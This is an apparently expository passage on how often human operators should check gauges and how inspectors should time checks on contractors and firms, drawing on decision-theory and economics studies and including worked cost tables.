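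Winterfeldt and Edwards describe payoffs as feeble instructions, because "they don't punish him much for not doing it". When the money hardly depends on the choice, people may try to be right as often as possible, save effort, or get bored. Winterfeldt and Edwards also warn that almost any orderly behavior resembles the optimal behavior of someone with less information. For example, the operator who looks every 12 minutes behaves like an ideal operator who believes that the controller fails once in 200 hours. They concede that they could not cite experiments showing the effects of flat optima on behavior, because few had separated these effects from limits on perception.

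Economists have had a similar dispute about auctions. In experiments, people tend to bid more than a simple theory predicts. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that researchers should measure the expected payoff that bidders give up, not how far their bids are from the prediction. By that measure, Harrison found the evidence too weak to reject the theory. Cox, Smith and Walker replied in a paper with the same title. They disputed that payoffs are the more natural data and noted that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

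Counting how often an operator checks the gauge can show that the operator doesn't follow the schedule, even if the operator loses nothing by it. A charge of complacency also requires evidence of harm, so the analyst has to calculate the payoff. Even a measurable loss shows only that the operator could have done better, since a rough habit may be the best choice for someone who would find keeping track of the time tiring.

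The flatness of the cost curve is a weaker defence of checking too rarely when there are many gauges or the deviation from the optimum is extreme. A company with 1,000 such gauges running day and night would lose about $876,000 a year if all its operators looked half as often as they should. Looking only once an hour costs five times the minimum, which is hard to excuse by uncertainty about c or λ.

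### A sharper standard with a deadline

Suppose the failed controller instead lets the pressure climb, and a relief valve opens after 40 seconds. The operator can prevent this only by looking within those 40 seconds. If each opening costs $500, the best interval between looks is 40 seconds. The six-minute schedule would catch only 11% of failures in time.

The next table shows what happens to an operator who looks half as often as the best schedule requires, under different kinds of loss.

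| Loss from a failure | Best interval | Cost per hour | Cost at twice the interval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 an hour until someone looks | 6 minutes | $0.40 | $0.50 | 25% |
| $500 unless someone looks within 40 seconds | 40 seconds | $1.80 | $5.90 | 228% |
| $500 unless someone looks in time, with the limit varying evenly from 20 to 60 seconds | 31 seconds | $2.81 | $4.75 | 69% |
| $90 unless someone looks within 40 seconds | 40 seconds or longer | $1.80 | $1.80 | 0% |

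With a fixed window and a $500 loss, looking half as often as needed is a serious failing, as it was in the flight simulation. Looking twice as often as needed doubles the cost for no benefit. An operator who looks every 40 seconds on average, but at random moments, catches only 63% of failures, at a cost of $5.48 an hour. The analyst therefore has to record the time between looks as well as the number of looks.

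The standard becomes less sharp if the window varies from one failure to the next, as the third row shows. Pressure rises faster in some failures than in others, so an interval slightly longer than the average window misses only some of them. Cost still rises almost three times as much as it does without a deadline.

The last row is the borderline case. At a loss of $90, the looks cost exactly as much as the failures they prevent, so every interval of 40 seconds or more costs the same. At $100 the operator should look every 40 seconds, and at $80 they should never look, so a small error in the estimated loss can reverse the recommendation. Such an error adds little cost near the border. At $100, never looking costs $2.00 an hour, only 11% more than looking every 40 seconds.

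A detection window gives a sharp standard if the loss is well above the border and the length of the window is known. A relief valve may meet these conditions, because engineers can calculate both the pressure rise and the loss from a release. Many other failures cause harm gradually, and the flat optimum applies to them.

### What operators know about the failure rate

The analyst in these examples knows that the controller fails once in 50 hours, but the operator may know only what they have seen. Suppose the operator starts with the right estimate and updates it as the generator's owner did. After 100 hours without a failure, the estimated rate falls to one failure in 150 hours, and the best interval between checks lengthens from six minutes to about ten.

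About one operator in seven would have such a quiet run by chance. These operators would look less often as time went on, as people do when they grow complacent, but they would have drawn a sensible conclusion from what they saw. An analyst can tell the two apart by calculating the interval from the evidence each operator had at the time, including anything learned in training. Calculating it from the true failure rate instead shows what the operator should have been told, which helps improve the training but is a less fair way to judge the person.

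The 40-second schedule is much less sensitive to such beliefs. With the lower estimate of the failure rate, the loss at which looking becomes worthwhile rises from $90 to $270. A $500 loss is still above that threshold, so the interval stays the same, and a quiet run doesn't justify looking less often in this task.

### When attention costs more at some times than others

The inspection models usually give every check the same cost, but an operator's other work comes in bursts. Suppose 15 quiet minutes, when a check costs 2 cents, alternate with 15 busy minutes, when it costs 18 cents. Using the average of 10 cents gives an interval of 13 minutes between checks, at a total cost of about 89 cents an hour.

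The operator can cut the cost by 45%, to about 49 cents an hour, by looking at the start of each quiet period, twice during it at five-minute intervals, and once at its end. The operator then leaves the gauge alone until the next quiet period. This means not looking during the 15 busiest minutes, which would seem like neglect to an observer who watched only those minutes.

This schedule works only if the operator can predict the busy periods and the loss builds up slowly. If busy periods come without warning, the operator cannot plan a look just before one and has to judge whether the current task can wait. With the relief valve's 40-second window and $500 loss, skipping the busy periods would miss nearly all the failures that happen in them. A look every 40 seconds is worthwhile unless it costs more than 11 cents. At 18 cents, the operator should stop looking during busy periods, even though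 failures then go unnoticed. An alarm or a second person would be a better solution.

### Systems that react to being checked

A controller fails at the same rate however often someone checks it, but people and organizations may change their behavior when they expect a check. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) lists studies in which monitoring changed opportunistic behavior in call centers, public procurement and teacher attendance. In another listed study, closer monitoring of newly hired factory workers improved their performance but could also make more of them leave.

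A contractor who services the controller could behave like Viscolani's taxpayer, who is honest only when an inspection is near. If a manager inspects the work every 30 days on known dates, the contractor could neglect it for 25 days and fix everything in the last five. With surprise inspections at the same average rate, the chance of an inspection in any five-day period is 15%, so the contractor has the same reason to do the work every day.

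*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses this choice for a regulator who inspects a firm. The firm benefits from a reputation for quality, and the regulator can learn its true quality only by inspecting it. If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections should come at fixed intervals, because one that follows soon after another reveals little new. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should be random, with the same chance of one at every moment. Restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random, while aircraft inspections follow a schedule based on flight hours.

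When both aims matter, the best policy combines inspections at a fixed time with random ones. After each inspection, the firm goes a fixed period without another. Some firms are inspected as soon as this period ends, and the rest face random inspections from then on.

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that the answer also depends on the kind of work. In their model, an employer hires someone for a project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and fires them if an inspection reveals shirking. Inspecting at fixed intervals is cheapest if effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, while inspecting at random is cheapest if effort mainly prevents a breakdown.

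An inspection can punish a shirker only if the project is still running when it happens. Someone who neglects maintenance expects a breakdown before long, so a distant inspection hardly worries them, but one that might come tomorrow does. Someone who shirks when working toward a breakthrough delays it, so the project lasts longer and they are more likely to still be there on a fixed inspection date. The wrong kind of schedule can cost many times more than the right one, because the ratio between the costs of the best fixed and the best random policy has no upper limit.

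The case for purely random inspections is weaker when inspections can miss evidence of shirking, because a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Ball and Knoepfle find that if inspections miss a lot, fixed intervals are best even for maintenance. If inspections are fairly accurate, the best policy is a fixed gap followed by random inspections. Varas and colleagues found the same pattern, but in their model it came from the regulator's wish for information.

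No single rule covers everyone who reacts to inspections. The right schedule depends on what they gain by neglect and when they expect to be caught. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies firms that are supposed to report their own violations. Fixed inspections achieve the most compliance in that model, and the inspector suspends them while a firm reports that it is out of compliance. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police can sometimes do best by concentrating their checks in random bursts, and finds support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

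A contractor's reaction to checks also undermines the inspection models' use of failure records, because the records show how often the controller fails only under the present schedule. Suppose the contractor's neglect makes the failure rate proportional to the interval between inspections. If the manager already inspects at the best interval, an analyst who treats the current failure rate as fixed will recommend an interval 41% longer. Adopting it will raise the failure rate and increase the total cost by 14%.

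Operators may react in the same way to being monitored. They may look at the gauge more often when they know an eye tracker is recording them than they do on an ordinary shift.
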